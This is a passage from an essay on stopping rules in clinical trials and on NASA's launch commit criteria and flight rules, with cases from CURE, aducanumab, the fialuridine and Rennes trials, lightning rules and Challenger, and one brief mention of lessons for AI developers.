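One argument for treating boundaries as guidelines is that a boundary usually covers only one endpoint. CURE tested clopidogrel, a drug that prevents blood clots, in patients with acute heart disease who were already taking aspirin. Its boundary for benefit was a z-score of 4 in the first half of the trial and 3 in the second. About two-thirds of the way through, the z-score for the main outcome (heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular disease) reached 3.3, which crossed the boundary. But the board, which included Wittes, had also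 seen a lot of minor bleeding, and seven bleeds in the brain on clopidogrel against one in the comparison group. It recommended continuing for the remaining three months. By the end, there had been seven bleeds inside the skull on clopidogrel and five in the comparison group, and clopidogrel had cut the main outcome by 20 percent. If the trial had stopped when the boundary was crossed, doctors would have had to weigh the drug's benefit against what looked like a sevenfold risk of brain haemorrhage.

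CURE is a weaker example of a board defying its stopping rule than it first appears. The rule was designed to make stopping harder, requiring two crossings at least three months apart before the board would even consider it. There had been only one.

Wittes thinks the committee made the opposite mistake in a trial of pimavanserin for psychosis in people with dementia. It recommended stopping the trial after the results crossed the boundary for benefit. The patients had several kinds of dementia, and a longer trial would have produced more evidence about each. In June 2022 the FDA's outside advisers voted 9 to 3 against recommending approval for those with Alzheimer's disease.

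Side effect counts can also mislead a committee about harm. Morain, O'Rourke and colleagues, in *Decisions About Early Termination*, point out that in trials run within ordinary medical care, staff may be in contact with one group more often than the other. That group then has more chances to report side effects, so a higher count may reflect the extra contact more than the treatment. A doctor who knew how the trial worked might notice this problem, but no formula applied to the count would reveal it.

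Some trial plans explicitly call for judgement. The WOMAN trial tested a drug for severe bleeding after childbirth. Its plan, *The effect of tranexamic acid on the risk of death and hysterectomy*, let the committee reveal results early only if they proved overall benefit or harm "beyond reasonable doubt" and would substantially change what informed doctors prescribed. The plan adds that no purely mathematical rule can define such proof, although a difference of at least three standard errors would generally be needed.

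A committee is free to ignore the boundary for benefit, but stopping before the data cross it raises the risk of wrongly concluding that the treatment works. Continuing after the data cross it does not raise that risk, because the trial has already met its standard of proof.

A binding futility rule requires a trial to stop whenever it looks hopeless. This prevents some false positives, so designers can lower the threshold for success slightly. But if they do, and the committee later ignores the futility boundary, the risk of a false positive exceeds the promised 5 percent. Wittes therefore tells designers not to lower the threshold and not to make futility rules binding.

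The main objection to this freedom is that outsiders can't see how committees use it. Stanev (2015), in *Data and Safety Monitoring Board and the Ratio Decidendi of the Trial*, argues that a board escapes most meaningful oversight when it alone sees the data and may also set aside the rules it agreed to. Unless its members publish their reasons, outsiders can't tell whether they continued past a boundary for excellent reasons or because they were tired or too fond of the treatment.

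Stanev's remedy is for monitoring boards to explain their decisions openly, as courts do. Like these boards, judges apply general rules to cases that the rule-writers did not foresee, but they publish their reasoning, and later courts follow it in similar cases. In 1991 the Supreme Court of Canada considered a rule that stopped a wife from testifying for the prosecution against her husband. The rule existed to protect marital harmony, but the couple had separated with no prospect of reconciliation, so the court changed the rule for couples like them. Under Stanev's proposal, each board decision would state the general principle behind it, and the published decisions would form a library for later boards to consult.

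A committee that explained its decision during a trial would reveal which treatment was ahead, but it could publish the explanation after the trial ended. The need for secrecy during the trial is therefore a weak argument against ever publishing. CTTI already encourages committee members to publish instructive cases, and the FDA may ask for a committee's records once a trial is complete. Using earlier decisions as precedent would be harder, because trials can differ in disease, drug and alternative treatments, and a committee could nearly always find a reason why an earlier decision doesn't apply. Publishing explanations would still provide most of the benefit of precedent, even if later committees felt free to disagree.

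### Aducanumab

Aducanumab was a drug for early Alzheimer's disease made by the American company Biogen. Two trials with the same design, Study 301 (ENGAGE) and Study 302 (EMERGE), compared a low and a high dose with a placebo. Halfway through, the committee was to declare futility if conditional power, the estimated chance of success, was below 20 percent in both trials.

The problem was that the rule calculated that chance by using pooled results from both trials to predict how the remaining patients in each one would do. At the time of the analysis, patients on the high dose were doing 18 percent worse than those on placebo in Study 301, and 15 percent better in Study 302. These differences largely cancelled out, which made the drug look nearly useless.

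| Trial | High dose compared with placebo | Conditional power from pooled results | Conditional power from the trial's own results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 301 | 18% worse | 0% | 0% |
| Study 302 | 15% better | 12% | 59% |

According to Wittes, the committee followed the rule exactly. A case study by UW SISCER (2022), a University of Washington summer institute, reports that the data cutoff was in December 2018 and that Biogen stopped both trials in March 2019. In June the FDA told the company that it would have been more appropriate not to declare futility.

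Six months after stopping Study 302, Biogen announced that the high dose had succeeded after all. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* reports that patients on placebo worsened by 1.74 points on an 18-point scale of impairment, and those on the high dose by 1.35. None of the FDA's outside advisers voted for the drug in November 2020. The agency approved it the next year anyway, and Biogen discontinued it in 2024.

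Pooling was defensible because it doubles the data, and identical trials of the same drug should give similar answers. But it also assumes that the effect stays the same as a trial goes on. In March 2017, Biogen had changed the protocol so that carriers of a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's could receive the full high dose. The futility analysis used roughly the first half of the patients, many of whom had enrolled before that change.

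A rule that judged each trial on its own results would have stopped Study 301 and let Study 302 finish, so someone who prefers firm rules can reply that Biogen chose a bad one. But the designers had to choose a rule before they knew that the trials' results would differ. A committee with permission to depart from the rule could have acted on that difference when it saw it. In Stanev's terms, the rule applied more broadly than its purpose justified. It was meant to spare patients a hopeless trial, but it also stopped Study 302, which had a 59 percent chance of success.

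Giving the committee discretion would also have been risky. If it had continued Study 302 and stopped Study 301, critics could have accused it of favoring whichever trial looked better, much as they later accused Biogen of trusting the good result and explaining away the bad one. The difference between the trials may have been largely due to chance, and nobody could restart them under the original conditions to find out.

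The episode supports using non-binding futility rules and publishing the reasons for a decision. Wittes notes that most press reports said both trials had failed the futility test and left out that the test used pooled data. If the committee's reasoning, including the 59 percent figure, had been published with the announcement, outside statisticians could have challenged the decision within days.

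### Harms with no boundary

The designers of the aducanumab trials at least knew what they wanted to measure, but many of the harms that end trials had no predefined stopping boundary.

A single case of a very unusual condition in a trial is sometimes enough to implicate a drug. The FDA's examples are agranulocytosis, a collapse in the number of certain white blood cells, and Stevens-Johnson syndrome, in which the skin blisters and peels. Heart attacks are common enough in older people that one case is almost no evidence against the drug, so the committee has to compare rates between the groups.

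Many protocols leave unforeseen harm to judgement. *Evaluating pharmacological THRomboprophylaxis in Individuals undergoing superficial endoVEnous treatment*, the protocol of a British trial of drugs to prevent blood clots after vein treatment, includes a formal interim analysis for futility but no statistical criterion for safety. The committee may recommend stopping if it thinks an excess of events amounts to avoidable harm. *Tranexamic Acid versus Placebo to Prevent Blood Transfusion during Radical Cystectomy*, a protocol for a trial in bladder cancer surgery, has no stopping rules and relies on clinical experts to assess serious adverse events.

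Other trials use an event trigger, which requires a pause after a single event of a specified kind. An event trigger needs no comparison group or running count, so it is the part of trial practice that AI developers could most easily copy. How well event triggers have worked in medicine has depended heavily on whether anyone recognised the event when it happened.

In 2020, AstraZeneca and the University of Oxford were testing a Covid-19 vaccine in several countries when a British volunteer developed neurological symptoms. Doctors suspected transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord. The company's standard review process required a pause after a potentially unexplained illness, although no stopping boundary covered such a case. AstraZeneca stopped vaccinations in all its trials on September 6, and independent experts reviewed the case.

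About 18,000 people had received a study vaccine by then, and one illness among them was not a statistical signal. Trials in Britain resumed on September 12, after a six-day pause, once the British regulator agreed. The American trial did not resume until October 23, after almost seven weeks. A written trigger had stopped every trial at once, but each regulator used its own judgement about the restart.

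The pause was a worthwhile precaution that caused little disruption, but it didn't reveal the vaccine's most notorious harm. In early 2021 doctors in Europe began to report a rare combination of blood clots and low platelet counts. It was far too uncommon to show up clearly in trials of tens of thousands of people, and regulators recognised it only after millions had been vaccinated.

In 2025, Intellia Therapeutics was testing a one-time gene-editing treatment for transthyretin amyloidosis, in which a misfolded protein builds up in the heart and nerves. The protocols for its two late-stage trials specified liver test results that would require a pause. A patient treated on September 30 met those criteria on October 24, with a severe rise in liver enzymes and raised bilirubin, a sign that the liver is failing to clear waste.

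On October 27 Intellia announced that it had paused dosing and screening in both trials. The FDA imposed a formal hold two days later. The patient, a man in his eighties, died on November 5. In late January 2026 the FDA allowed the smaller trial to resume, with closer monitoring of patients' livers, while the larger one remained on hold.

The event trigger worked about as well as one can. The protocol described the event, a blood test detected it, and the company acted within three days. Even so, the pause could not protect the hundreds of people who had already received the treatment, because a gene edit cannot be undone.

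In 1993, researchers at NIH gave fialuridine, an experimental antiviral drug, to 15 patients with chronic hepatitis B. The protocol set a 24-week course at one of two doses, with examinations and blood tests every week or two. There was no placebo group. In the thirteenth week, one patient suddenly developed liver failure and a dangerous build-up of lactic acid. The researchers ended the trial as an emergency and told all the patients to stop taking the drug.

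The damage continued after patients stopped taking the drug. Seven patients developed severe liver toxicity. Five died, and two survived after liver transplants. Fialuridine had been harming the mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, for weeks before the regular tests gave a clear warning.

Earlier signs of fialuridine's toxicity had looked like hepatitis. Liver enzymes often rise when the immune system attacks infected cells, so doctors could read a rise as evidence that the drug was working. Some participants in earlier, shorter trials had died months after taking the drug, and their doctors had attributed the deaths to hepatitis or other illnesses. A stopping rule triggered by "unexplained" liver failure would have been little use because doctors already had explanations. And because the harm appeared weeks after the dose, even stopping immediately after the first recognised case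 was too late to prevent the others.

In Rennes, France, the contract research company Biotrial was testing the drug BIA 10-2474 on healthy volunteers for the Portuguese firm Bial. Biotrial planned to give each group of volunteers a higher dose than the last and to review safety before each increase. Earlier groups had shown no serious problems. On January 6, 2016, six men began a planned ten-day course of 50 milligrams a day, and two others took a placebo.

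On the evening of January 10, after the fifth dose, one of the six fell ill and went to hospital. The next morning staff gave the other five their sixth dose. Biotrial halted the trial later that day as the first man's condition worsened. He died on January 17. Four of the other five developed neurological symptoms, some severe.

The trial stopped less than a day after the first man was admitted to hospital, a faster response than in any of the other three cases except perhaps fialuridine. But volunteers received a dose every morning, so the time before the next dose was what mattered. French health inspectors criticised Biotrial for continuing without finding out how the man in hospital was doing and without telling the other volunteers, who might have refused.

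In the Rennes trial, safety reviews were planned between dose groups, but the emergency occurred while one group was still being dosed. In 2017 the European Medicines Agency revised its guidance on early trials to ask for explicit stopping rules, including a halt after a single serious reaction that the drug may have caused. Doctors applying such a rule must still decide whether the drug is a plausible cause. In Rennes, they could have withheld the sixth dose while they investigated.

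## Launch commit criteria and flight rules

In the Rennes trial, the next dose went ahead unless someone stopped it. By contrast, a rocket launch team may not continue until it has shown that a long list of written conditions, called launch commit criteria, has been met. After liftoff, flight controllers work from flight rules, which set out in advance what to do if a given part fails or the weather worsens.

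*Crew Transportation Operations Standards* (2015), NASA's guidance for companies that carry astronauts, states that launch commit criteria are meant to minimize "real-time rationalization" when something abnormal happens during a countdown. A tired engineer who badly wants to launch can usually think of a reason why a strange reading is harmless.

### What a criterion contains

A criterion specifies a quantity to measure, its limit, when in the countdown the limit applies, and what the team must do if a reading violates the limit. A written rationale tells the people applying the limit what it protects. NASA's guidance adds the limit's history and the names of the people with authority over it.

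One of the Space Shuttle's cold-weather criteria shows how these parts work together. NASA's *Launch Commit Criteria and Background*, in the edition that applied from STS-129 in 2009, barred the team from filling the shuttle's external tank if the air had averaged less than 41.3°F over the previous 24 hours, or had dropped below 33°F at any time. The aim was to limit ice on the vehicle and the launch pad. At Kennedy Space Center, a typical day that averages 41.3°F has a low of about 32.9°F, just above freezing. The second limit, which is the freezing point plus one degree for instrument error, covered days when the temperature varied more than usual. NASA chose cautious limits, rather than basing them on the tolerance of a particular part, so that engineers would not have to run a thermal analysis before every cold-weather fuelling.

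Another criterion, which applied from the start of fuelling until five minutes before liftoff, prohibited launch if the air had been below a minimum temperature for more than 30 consecutive minutes. In 1988, two years after cold weather contributed to the loss of Challenger, the minimum was 37°F in winds of at least 5 knots and 47°F in calmer air, according to NASA documents reprinted in the National Academies' *Proposed Weather Factors Governing Launch Commit Criteria and Flight Rules*. The limit was higher in calm air presumably because a tank of very cold fuel chills the still air around it. By 2009 NASA had replaced the two numbers with a table of wind speeds and humidity levels.

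The 2009 edition also had a formula for deciding when the shuttle had warmed up enough to launch. It kept a running total of heat, subtracting for every five-minute period below the limit and adding for every period at or above it. In a 5-knot wind, each degree below the limit subtracted 4 units a minute, so 40 minutes at one degree below subtracted 160. If the air then returned exactly to the limit around midday, daylight restored about 3.4 units a minute even under cloud, and the violation cleared after about 50 minutes. At night, the air had to rise above the limit before the total started to recover. The team could calculate when it might resume instead of relying on someone's judgment that the shuttle was warm enough.

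NASA's *Artemis II Weather Criteria* (2026) kept many of the Shuttle's numbers almost unchanged. The Shuttle wind limits in this table are from 1988 and the others are from the later edition.

| Condition | Space Shuttle | Artemis II |
|---|---|---|
| Average temperature in the 24 hours before fuelling | At least 41.3°F | At least 41.4°F |
| Hot weather | No launch after more than 30 minutes above 99°F | No launch after 30 minutes above 94.5°F |
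| Wind near the ground | Up to 22 knots steady, 32 in gusts | Gusts up to 29–39 knots, depending on height |
| Lightning within 10 nautical miles (18.5 km) of the flight path | Wait 30 minutes, with listed exceptions | Wait 30 minutes, with listed exceptions |
| Electric field of 1,500 volts per metre at the ground nearby | Wait 15 minutes | Wait 15 minutes, with listed exceptions |

The Shuttle's weather team needed "clear and convincing evidence" that no lightning criterion was violated. If the team could not tell whether a cloud was dangerous, the Shuttle could not launch. The current lightning standard (NASA, 2023) keeps that burden of proof. If it is unclear which of several criteria applies to a cloud, the launch operator must apply them all. Operators may not switch off an instrument to appear compliant.

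Weather officers also had what the 1988 documents call the "good sense rule". If they saw a danger that no criterion covered, they reported it to the launch director, who could hold the countdown even though every reading was within limits. The director did not have the same discretion to launch when a reading was out of limits. A waiver is a recorded decision to proceed although a criterion is not met, and by 2009 NASA had stated that nobody could waive the Shuttle's weather criteria. Under NASA's looser guidance for private companies, a criterion should include any justification for continuing despite a violation, which at least encourages engineers to write down the exceptions beforehand.

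### The Artemis II countdown

The Artemis II countdown began on Monday, March 30, 2026, at 4:44 p.m. in Florida. According to NASA's schedule (2026), the team used two clocks. The "L minus" clock showed the actual time left until the planned liftoff. The "T minus" clock followed the sequence of tasks and stopped during planned holds.

Launch day included three long holds: one of 2 hours 45 minutes around the decision to start fuelling, one of 1 hour 10 minutes once the tanks were full, and one of 30 minutes before the final ten minutes of the count. The holds gave engineers time to catch up or fix a small fault without delaying the launch, so reporting a problem did not automatically mean missing the launch date.

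The team needed some of that time. At 5 p.m. on April 1, NASA's *Artemis II Launch Day Updates* (2026) reported a fault in communications with the flight termination system, which lets safety officers on the ground destroy a rocket that veers off course. NASA would not launch without assurance that the system would work. Engineers devised and ran a test of the equipment and had resolved the problem by 5:15. The odd battery reading on the capsule's escape system appeared with 52 minutes left in the countdown. Newsday reported that the team could investigate while the count continued, but could not let it pass the six-minute mark without confidence in the batteries.

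At 6:19 the team extended the last hold to finish its preparations. Launch director Charlie Blackwell-Thompson then conducted the go/no-go poll, in which the people responsible for the main systems each report whether they are ready. She needed a unanimous "go". The poll includes judgements that sensors can't make, such as whether an engineer is satisfied with the explanation for a strange reading.

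After the poll, the ground launch sequencer took over for the last ten minutes of the count, issuing commands and checking thousands of sensors. It must give its own "go" before certain steps, including pressurizing the fuel tanks at six minutes and starting the rocket's auxiliary power units at four. Thirty seconds before liftoff, the rocket's flight computer takes control.

If the count stops during those ten minutes, the options depend on how far it has gone.

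| Time left when the clock stops | What the team may do |
|---|---|
| 6 minutes | Hold for as long as the launch window allows, then resume |
| Between 6 minutes and 1 minute 30 seconds | Hold for up to 3 minutes and resume, or go back to 10 minutes |
| Between 1 minute 30 seconds and the handover to the flight computer | Go back to 10 minutes, if enough of the window remains |
| After the handover | End the attempt for the day |

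Engineers have fewer options as the countdown proceeds because the rocket becomes harder to return to a safe waiting state. With 1 minute 30 seconds left, for example, its core stage switches to its own batteries. Davenport (2026) reported in *Artemis II Wet Dress Rehearsal, critical milestone to launch* that the February rehearsal stopped with 5 minutes 15 seconds left in the countdown. If the countdown had stopped at that point on launch day, engineers would have had three minutes to deal with a hydrogen leak before they had to reset the clock to ten minutes.

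Artemis II lifted off at 6:35 p.m. on April 1, eleven minutes after its two-hour window opened. The four astronauts flew around the Moon and splashed down safely off San Diego on April 10 (NASA, 2026). The launch team had dealt with two late faults without needing an exception to the rules.

### Flight rules

Launch commit criteria mostly govern whether to launch, while flight rules cover the many decisions after that. NASA's 2015 guidance lists four kinds of content for flight rules: who has authority over what, the limits of the hardware and crew, precautions against known hazards, and decisions made ahead of time. One precaution is to turn equipment off before connecting its cables, to prevent electric shock. One decision made ahead of time is whether a spacecraft should continue towards the space station if a particular computer fails. NASA wants controllers to make timely, informed decisions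 about whether to continue or end a mission, and it asks engineers to support each decision with analysis they have already checked.

NASA began writing such rules around 1960 for Project Mercury, its first crewed programme. It called them mission rules and expanded them for the Moon flights. Even the machine on which astronauts practised lunar landings had its own NASA *Mission Rules* (1969), with sections on its engine, rockets and ground support. Controllers could still revise "final" rules until the flight. NASA's *Apollo 12 Final Flight Mission Rules* (1969) was dated September 10, but the controllers issued a second revision on October 31, two weeks before the launch.

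The Shuttle program had one volume of rules for all flights and an annex for each mission. NASA's *Joint Shuttle-ISS Operational Flight Rules Annex* (2006), written for a mission to the International Space Station, has signature lines for American, Russian and Canadian officials. The partners had to agree on the rules before the shuttle arrived.

Under the shuttle's 1988 rule on landing weather, a single equipment failure tightened the limits for a later landing decision. The shuttle had three auxiliary power units, which drove the hydraulic pumps for its steering and brakes. With all three working, it could land in daylight with a crosswind of up to 12 knots, the point at which pilots in a simulator found the shuttle hard to handle. If one unit failed, the limit fell to 10 knots, and turbulence could be no worse than light.

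Suppose one unit fails in orbit, and forecasters expect a crosswind averaging 6 knots with gusts of 11. The limit applies to gusts, so controllers now have to choose another runway or landing time, even though the shuttle can still land on its two remaining units. Before the failure, they could have accepted this runway in the same weather.

According to the written rationale, a second failure would leave the shuttle landing with only one working unit, and so with weaker steering and brakes. The lower limit leaves enough margin for that. A controller watching a shuttle fly normally might not have thought of this, or might have decided that a one-knot difference did not justify another day in space.

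### Stopping after liftoff

Before liftoff, the team can usually stop and leave the rocket where it is. In *A Survey Of The Lightning Launch Commit Criteria*, Roeder and McNamara of the Air Force's 45th Weather Squadron, which forecast the weather for launches in Florida, put the cost of a called-off launch at between $150,000 and more than $1 million, depending on the rocket. They also mention the strain on people who have to go through it again. Both are small compared with losing a crew, so a launch team can reasonably stop on weak evidence.

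After liftoff there is no such safe state to return to. Aborting, which means ending a flight early, is itself dangerous. A shuttle that lost an engine on the way up might have to glide to a runway in Europe or Africa, and it had only one chance to land.

The 1988 flight rules therefore applied different limits to the same runway before and after liftoff. Normally, the shuttle could launch only if the cloud base at an emergency landing site across the Atlantic was at least 10,000 feet high and visibility there was at least 7 miles. Good landing aids could reduce these limits to 8,000 feet and 5 miles.

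After an engine failure, controllers could sometimes send the shuttle to that runway whatever the cloud or visibility, provided two navigation systems were working there. Each remaining engine would shut down automatically if its readings left their safe range. The crew could disable this protection so that a faulty sensor would not shut down another engine, but an engine with a real fault might then explode. NASA judged that landing blind was less risky than continuing to fly with the protection disabled. It also accepted poor weather at a runway if the only alternative was to come down in the sea and the landing had a reasonable chance of success.

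Thunderstorm limits changed in the same way. While the shuttle was still in orbit, the landing site had to be at least 30 nautical miles from any storm. Once the crew had committed to landing, the required distance from a storm cloud fell to 5 nautical miles. The storm was just as dangerous, but the limit was looser because the crew could do little to avoid it except switch runways or change their turn onto the runway.

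The difference explains why launch teams put so much effort into the decision to launch. It also means that launch criteria have to cover conditions wherever a crew might come down if something goes wrong. Before boarding, the Artemis II astronauts received a briefing on the weather and waves at possible abort sites along their path.

### How NASA learned about lightning

Before November 1969, the only lightning rule for American rockets was to avoid flying through thunderstorms. That month, Apollo 12 launched through cloud, and lightning hit it twice on the way up. The crew had to restore some of the spacecraft's systems in flight but went on to land on the Moon.

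The rocket had triggered the lightning. Roeder and McNamara explain that a rocket and its hot exhaust form a long electrical conductor. As it rises into an electric field, it concentrates the field around it, sometimes more than a hundredfold, until the air breaks down and a spark forms. A rocket can set off lightning in a field a hundred times weaker than natural lightning needs, and inside clouds that would never produce a flash by themselves. The ordinary field beneath a clear sky, a few hundred volts per metre, is too weak for a rocket to trigger lightning. The basic limit in the modern rules is 1,000 volts per metre at the ground.

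Launch records support this explanation. Cape Canaveral has some of the most frequent lightning in the United States, while Vandenberg, the launch base in California, has some of the least. Yet before NASA and the Air Force revised the rules in 1998, the lightning criteria had stopped 5.4 percent of launches at Vandenberg and 4.7 percent at Cape Canaveral. If the criteria had mainly detected thunderstorms, they should have stopped a much larger share of launches at Cape Canaveral.

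After Apollo 12, NASA wrote the first rules to cover triggered lightning. In 1976 an Atlas rocket may have triggered a strike that disturbed its radio signals for about 30 seconds. The rocket completed its mission, apparently nobody investigated the event closely, and the rules did not change.

On March 26, 1987, the uncrewed rocket Atlas/Centaur-67 triggered lightning that disrupted its guidance electronics. The guidance system sent a false steering command, and the rocket turned sideways and began to break apart. Safety officers destroyed what remained to keep debris from falling on populated areas. Several groups then proposed new rules, some of which conflicted, and NASA and the Air Force set up a panel of lightning scientists to reconcile them. A major revision of the rules followed in 1988.

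NASA reported in its 2023 standard that no rocket launched in the United States had triggered or flown into lightning since that accident. After confirmed strikes on two rockets in 18 years, 36 years without one is strong evidence that the rules work. But nobody has launched a comparison group into the clouds that the rules forbid, so nobody knows how many strikes they have prevented. By one count, the rules had also delayed 35 percent of launches from Florida and caused nearly 5 percent to be called off, and most of those rockets might have flown safely.

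NASA and the Air Force have tried to reduce that cost by measuring clouds. In the early 1990s, researchers flew an aircraft carrying electric field sensors through clouds near the launch site, and the results allowed rockets to fly through somewhat taller cumulus clouds than before. Forecasters had noticed that the electric field at the ground sometimes rose above the limit just after sunrise, even without significant clouds nearby. In 1996 this nearly stopped a shuttle launch. NASA sent up balloon sensors that summer and found that the strong field was confined to a layer of air too thin to trigger lightning, so the panel's experts wrote an exception.

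In each case, people loosened the rule between launches, after an experiment. The engineers waiting for the sunrise field to fade in 1996 probably suspected, correctly, that it was harmless, but they could not launch on that suspicion. Today an operator who wants to use a different lightning criterion must show clearly and convincingly that it is at least as safe as NASA's.

### Rules that protect the public

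NASA's criteria protect its own crews and spacecraft. Private companies also have to protect people uninvolved in the launch. *Launch safety rules* (2008), section 417.113 of the US federal regulations for commercial spaceflight, required a company to have written safety rules for each launch and to follow all of them.

The launch rules had to include "flight-commit criteria" listing every condition that must hold before liftoff. The company had to check that ships, aircraft and people were where its safety analysis assumed, that the rocket would not hit anything already in orbit, and that at least two sources were tracking it. It also had to record the conditions at liftoff and verify that they met the criteria, so inspectors could later compare the decision with the rule.

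Criteria like these are precondition rules, which forbid the next step until someone has shown that the listed conditions hold. The company's rules also had to limit the length and number of the launch crew's shifts and provide for rest between them, because an exhausted crew can misread even a sound criterion.

A second set of rules covered the flight itself. The flight safety system had to end the flight if tracking data showed the rocket crossing a safety limit, or if tracking failed and did not return within a time calculated beforehand. After that time, the rocket could reach people on the ground, and without tracking the safety officers could not tell whether it was still on course.

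The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses commercial launches, replaced these rules in 2021 with Part 450, which still requires written flight commit criteria but gives companies more choice in how to meet the agency's safety goals. For lightning, a company can use criteria that the agency accepts, such as NASA's, or fly a rocket designed to continue safely after a strike. That seems reasonable, since avoiding lightning is only one way to keep a flight safe. It also requires more judgment from the agency, because checking that a rocket can withstand lightning is harder than checking how far away a cloud is.

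### What the criteria measure

The hormone trial's board needed hundreds of cancer cases to detect the treatment's harm, whereas NASA developed its lightning criteria after lightning struck two rockets, one of which was lost. Once engineers understood how a strike begins, they could measure the electric field that makes one possible instead of working out how often lightning destroys rockets. Researchers could then use an aircraft to study the danger without launching a rocket.

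Like the hydrogen limit, other launch criteria are based on conditions that lead to failure rather than on counts of injuries or lost rockets. Engineers know from physics and from earlier accidents that ice can damage a spacecraft and that a strong gust can push a rocket into its tower.

One of the 1988 criteria does mention deaths. If a rocket exploded near the pad, certain weather conditions could focus the blast on nearby towns. The team had to hold or call off the launch if the predicted risk exceeded 1 death in 100,000, and a military commander had to review any risk between that and 1 in a million. But a simulation calculated the risk from weather balloon readings, so the figure could rise without anyone having died.

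Measuring conditions can also expose a bad limit before it causes an accident. The lightning rules used to define the edge of a cloud by a radar echo threshold of 10 on the standard scale. During the flights of 2000 and 2001, researchers found electric fields strong enough to trigger lightning where the echo was only about 5. Rockets had flown under the old definition for years without a strike, so the problem did not show up in the accident record. In 2003 NASA and the Air Force lowered the threshold to zero.

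## When launch criteria were silent, waived or rewritten

NASA's old definition of a cloud's edge was wrong for years, but the agency never lost a rocket because of it. However, fourteen astronauts died on two Space Shuttle flights, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, even though both flights had gone through a long series of safety reviews.

### No limit for the booster joints

The shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. At ignition the pressure bent the joint slightly open, and the rings had a fraction of a second to fill the gap. Cold rubber is slow to spring back. In 1985 Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, squeezed rings between metal plates and then moved the plates apart to mimic the joint opening. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds.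 At 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers ended the test after ten minutes.

On January 27, 1986, the day before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature might fall to about 22°F overnight. In a conference call that evening, they advised NASA not to launch with the O-rings colder than 53°F. That was the O-ring temperature on the coldest previous launch, a year earlier, when hot gas had got past the first ring in a joint and blackened the grease behind it. The engineers wanted to stay within the range of temperatures at which the shuttle had already flown, and did not claim to know the temperature at which a joint would fail.

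NASA's launch criteria set a minimum of 31°F for the outside air and limits for a few booster parts, such as batteries, but none for the joints. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, objected to adding one. In his own account, quoted in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), he argued that Thiokol was proposing "to generate a new Launch Commit Criteria on the eve of launch", after 24 successful flights under the existing ones. He added that with a 53°F limit, the shuttle might not fly until April.

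The night before a launch is a bad time to loosen a rule, because everyone knows how the new number will affect the schedule. Tightening one that late is easier to justify, since a needless limit usually just causes a delay. Mulloy's objection also wrongly assumed that the people who wrote the criteria had considered the joints and seen no need for a limit. At the Rogers Commission's hearings, vice chairman Neil Armstrong asked why no criterion covered the seals' temperature. Mulloy answered that the engineers working on the seals had been trying to improve the joint, and he doubted they had thought about launch criteria. When the astronaut Sally Ride suggested that NASA lacked the data to know whether it needed a limit, or what the limit should be, he agreed.

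One existing temperature limit gave false comfort. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, argued that NASA had supposedly qualified the booster motor only for 40°F and above. Mulloy replied that the limit referred to the propellant's average temperature, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this absurd, because the propellant was so large and well insulated that several hours at 100 below zero would cool it by only a few degrees. It would therefore meet the limit no matter how cold the joints became.

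Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. A senior vice president told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then recommended launching. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening it had somehow ended up trying to prove that the motor would not work. Roger Boisjoly, one of the two engineers who argued hardest against launching, could not quantify his concern when someone on the call asked him to. Mulloy denied that anyone had reversed the burden of proof, and said he questioned the logic of every recommendation he received. But nobody could have proved that the motor would fail. The physicist Richard Feynman pointed out at the hearings that anyone who had shown that all the joints would fail would have been wrong, because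 five of them held.

The flight records held better evidence than anyone presented that night. The managers compared only the flights with damaged rings and found no pattern, since damage had occurred at both 53°F and 75°F. According to the Rogers Commission, all four flights at 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance of all four coldest flights being among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission chose the cutoff between cold and warm after seeing the data, but it would have partly met the demand for numbers.

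Mulloy did not tell the shuttle managers above him about the dispute, because he saw no violation of the launch criteria and so no need for a waiver. Early the next morning, a team inspecting the launch pad for ice measured about 25°F on the left booster and 8°F near the bottom of the right one. It did not report the readings. Its leader explained to the Rogers Commission that there were no temperature requirements for that part of the booster.

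By liftoff at 11:38 a.m., the air had warmed to 36°F, which was within the limit. A joint near the bottom of the right booster leaked, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into the flight. Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known of the engineers' advice, and that he would expect the criteria to include such a limit.

### A constraint with six waivers

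The seals did have another kind of written rule, a "launch constraint". In June 1985 Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from a booster flown in April and found that the first ring had never sealed and that gas had worn away part of the second. Mulloy responded by imposing the constraint, which by Marshall's definition meant the shuttle could not launch until engineers had fixed the problem or had good reason to believe it would not occur on the next flight.

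Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. According to a handwritten note on the problem report, which the Rogers Commission obtained, the project manager could lift it, and Mulloy held that post. NASA's procedures required him to report launch constraints to the next level of management, but the managers there apparently never learned of this one. When asked what a constraint meant in practice, Mulloy said that the team had to present its latest observations at the readiness review and show that they fell within past experience.

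That experience kept expanding. NASA designed the joint expecting no erosion of the rings. Once erosion appeared, engineers calculated the maximum possible erosion, 0.090 inches, and compared it with the most a ring could lose and still seal, which they first put at 0.095 inches and later at 0.125. The ring from the April flight had lost 0.171. NASA concluded that a weak leak test had failed to reveal a bad seal, and relied on a newer test at twice the pressure. But the higher pressure blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. After the change, 88 percent of flights showed damage at the nozzle joint.

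In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem, though its engineers were still looking for a solution. When the commission asked Thiokol's Brian Russell why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said he had rejected the request, but on January 23 someone at Marshall recorded the problem as closed anyway. So the constraint did not come up at Challenger's reviews. Even if it had, it would have covered only the nozzle joint, and a different kind of joint failed.

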